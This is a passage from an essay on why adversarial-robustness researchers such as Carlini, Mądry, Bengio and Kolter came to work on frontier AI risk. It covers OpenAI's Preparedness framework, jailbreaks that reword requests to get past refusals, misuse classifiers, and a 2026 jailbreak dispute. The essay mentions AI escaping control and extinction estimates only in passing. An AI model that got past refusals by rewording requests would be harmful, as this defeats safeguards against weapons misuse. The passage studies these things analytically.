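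Mądry and his colleagues at MIT gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017. In March 2023 he told a US House subcommittee that government could not leave the direction of AI to large technology companies. Later that year he took leave from MIT to head OpenAI's new Preparedness team, whose job was to anticipate catastrophic dangers from the company's models.

His team's first framework, published in December 2023, would have looked familiar to robustness researchers. OpenAI would test each model for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, help with biological and other weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It would rate each danger on a four-step scale, from low to critical, and release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. The framework defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage,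 or severe harm or death to many people. This definition included existential risk but was much broader, so a person could lead the team without expecting extinction.

Mądry led OpenAI's Preparedness team for less than a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a project on AI reasoning and said he would continue to do some safety work. He has said little in public about how likely he thinks extinction is, and the move makes it harder to infer his views from his career, because research on reasoning may make models safer but mainly makes them more capable.

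### Why frontier laboratories needed robustness researchers

Robustness researchers found in language models what Gilmer's group had looked for in 2018, a real product that many people have a reason to attack. An attacker gains far more by getting past a chatbot's refusal than by making an image classifier label a cat as guacamole.

A refusal has to work for every way of wording a request, much as a defence for an image classifier has to work for every permitted change to a picture. Carlini told alignment researchers in 2024 that it was easy to make a model look aligned, because it will refuse if someone asks it outright how to end humanity. But the same question, he said, can be put in countless other ways. In a passage that Willison reproduced, he told them they had "a harder problem and maybe less time" than the people who had spent ten years failing to protect image classifiers.

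Robustness researchers had also learned to distrust a defence that had only faced its designers' own attacks. To find out whether a safeguard will hold, a company needs people who will seriously try to defeat it. Carlini chose Anthropic over starting a security non-profit or applying for a university post mainly for this reason. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he wanted to influence the design of the largest models before companies released them, and could not do so as well from outside.

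This became urgent as models gained knowledge and skill. Being able to talk a model out of a refusal matters little if the model knows nothing dangerous, but it matters a great deal if the model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Carlini had always thought of software as a tool, like a hammer, and would never restrict access to a program just because criminals might use it. But he also thinks private citizens shouldn't enrich uranium in their garages. In 2025 models still seemed to him more like hammers than enriched uranium, although he would not promise to think so forever. He advised researchers to write down in advance which model capabilities would change their minds.

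By late 2025, Carlini noted, Anthropic and OpenAI were already running classifiers on most or all of their traffic to catch people seeking help with biological weapons. These classifiers are distantly related to the spam filters with which adversarial machine learning began, and they face the same kind of determined opponent.

In June 2026 a jailbreak of an Anthropic model set off a dispute with the US government over export controls, and the company's newest models went offline. Willison quoted an Axios report that one way out was to make sure nobody could jailbreak the models, though perfect resistance might be impossible. Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially narrow and said that nobody had found one that worked universally. Resistance to attack, which Carlini had once studied with cats and guacamole, now affected whether Anthropic could sell its models. He was reportedly one of three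 Anthropic employees due to meet the Commerce Department about the dispute.

Preventing jailbreaks would still leave a good deal of misuse. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini asked readers to imagine that jailbreaks no longer existed. A person who wants help finding a flaw in a program might intend to repair it or to exploit it, and a model with no information about the person can't tell which. Refusing every request that could contribute to harm would mean refusing nearly everything.

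The new work still assumed a human attacker, as the old threat model did. Nicholas Carlini's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes his subject as "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models". That description leaves out bad things a model might do by itself. Laboratories can therefore employ many robustness researchers on catastrophic misuse without persuading any of them that AI might escape human control.

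### What changed their minds

Growing capability is the best-supported explanation for these moves. Carlini says he moved because models had passed every limit he had set for them. Bengio changed course within months of ChatGPT's release, as did Hinton, who had not specialised in robustness. Kolter spoke of an explosion in model capabilities that almost nobody had foreseen.

But everyone in machine learning saw the same progress, and most did not become publicly alarmed. LeCun, who worked with Bengio for years and shared the Turing Award with him, thinks discussions of existential risk are ridiculous and expects AI to bring a new era of prosperity, according to The New York Times. Progress probably alarms people most when it breaks an assumption that had reassured them. Carlini had believed that predicting the next word could lead only so far, and Bengio that human-level AI was decades away.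 LeCun still thinks language models lack something essential, so their successes do not alarm him in the same way.

Employment might also explain some of the change. Three of the four took positions connected with companies that build frontier models, and Marcus argues that such companies profit from talk of how dangerous their products are. Employees may come to share their colleagues' worries, or feel more comfortable about their jobs if they believe they are there to prevent a disaster.

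The order of events in Carlini's career counts against this. He spent seven years at Google, which also trains language models, and for several of them he thought the models were toys. Before he left, he had warned alignment researchers that their safeguards were weak. Carlini wrote that he left mainly because Google DeepMind's leadership had made it too difficult to publish security research. When he accepted the job at Anthropic, he did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years. However, he had already agreed to join Anthropic when he published his long essay on AI's risks, so the job could have influenced it. He has acknowledged that he would benefit financially if language models succeed and has told readers to bear that in mind.

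Working at Anthropic evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same view on extinction, although the company may attract people who take the question seriously. Carlini mostly disagrees with the prediction that everyone will die, while CBS News reported Evan Hubinger's much grimmer estimate in September 2026 under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Bengio kept his university post and founded a non-profit, so a job at a frontier company can't explain his change of view.

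Nobody can separate the influence of Kolter's and Mądry's roles at OpenAI from that of their opinions, because the roles are the main evidence of those opinions. OpenAI may have chosen them because they were already concerned about AI catastrophe, knew how to test a model against attackers, or were respected professors who would reassure regulators.

Carlini's ten years of experience in robustness research gave him a strong reason to doubt that developers could make powerful models behave reliably, and he has used that experience to warn others. But he was unconcerned for most of that time, and his experience seems to have alarmed him only once he also believed that models would soon be able to do serious harm. His background then influenced which dangers he chose to work on. Bengio's background may have delayed his concern, if the weakness he studied was one reason he thought human-level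 AI was a long way off.

There is less evidence that the engineering-first framing persuaded any of them. Carlini helped write its best-known academic statement, but he attributes his own shift to the progress of language models. The framing may have helped indirectly, by making safety a respectable subject for him before he had other reasons to care about it. His essays don't give enough detail about 2021 to show whether it did.

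### The trouble with choosing four famous people

These four people were chosen because they moved towards frontier AI risk, so their cases can't show how often robustness researchers do so. If 2,000 people had worked seriously on robustness by 2022 and only 1% of them later became worried about catastrophe, that would still be 20 people, far more than the four listed here. Such a list could be compiled even if robustness researchers were less likely than translation researchers to change their minds.

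Fame makes the selection bias worse. Frontier companies recruit well-known researchers, journalists interview them, and readers share their essays. An unknown researcher who became as frightened as Bengio might change the subject of one grant application and never tell anyone. An unknown researcher who stopped worrying about extinction might do the same. People also seldom publish long essays about becoming less concerned.

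Prominent researchers can also change direction more easily than junior ones. Carlini acknowledged that it was a privilege to be able to leave an otherwise excellent job over a disagreement. Several funders were interested in his possible non-profit, and Anthropic made him an offer, with assurances about his research freedom that he was not sure other people would get. Bengio could found a new organisation late in a celebrated career. A doctoral student with a grant to raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 might read the same essays and agree with them, but still be committed to the grant for another three years.
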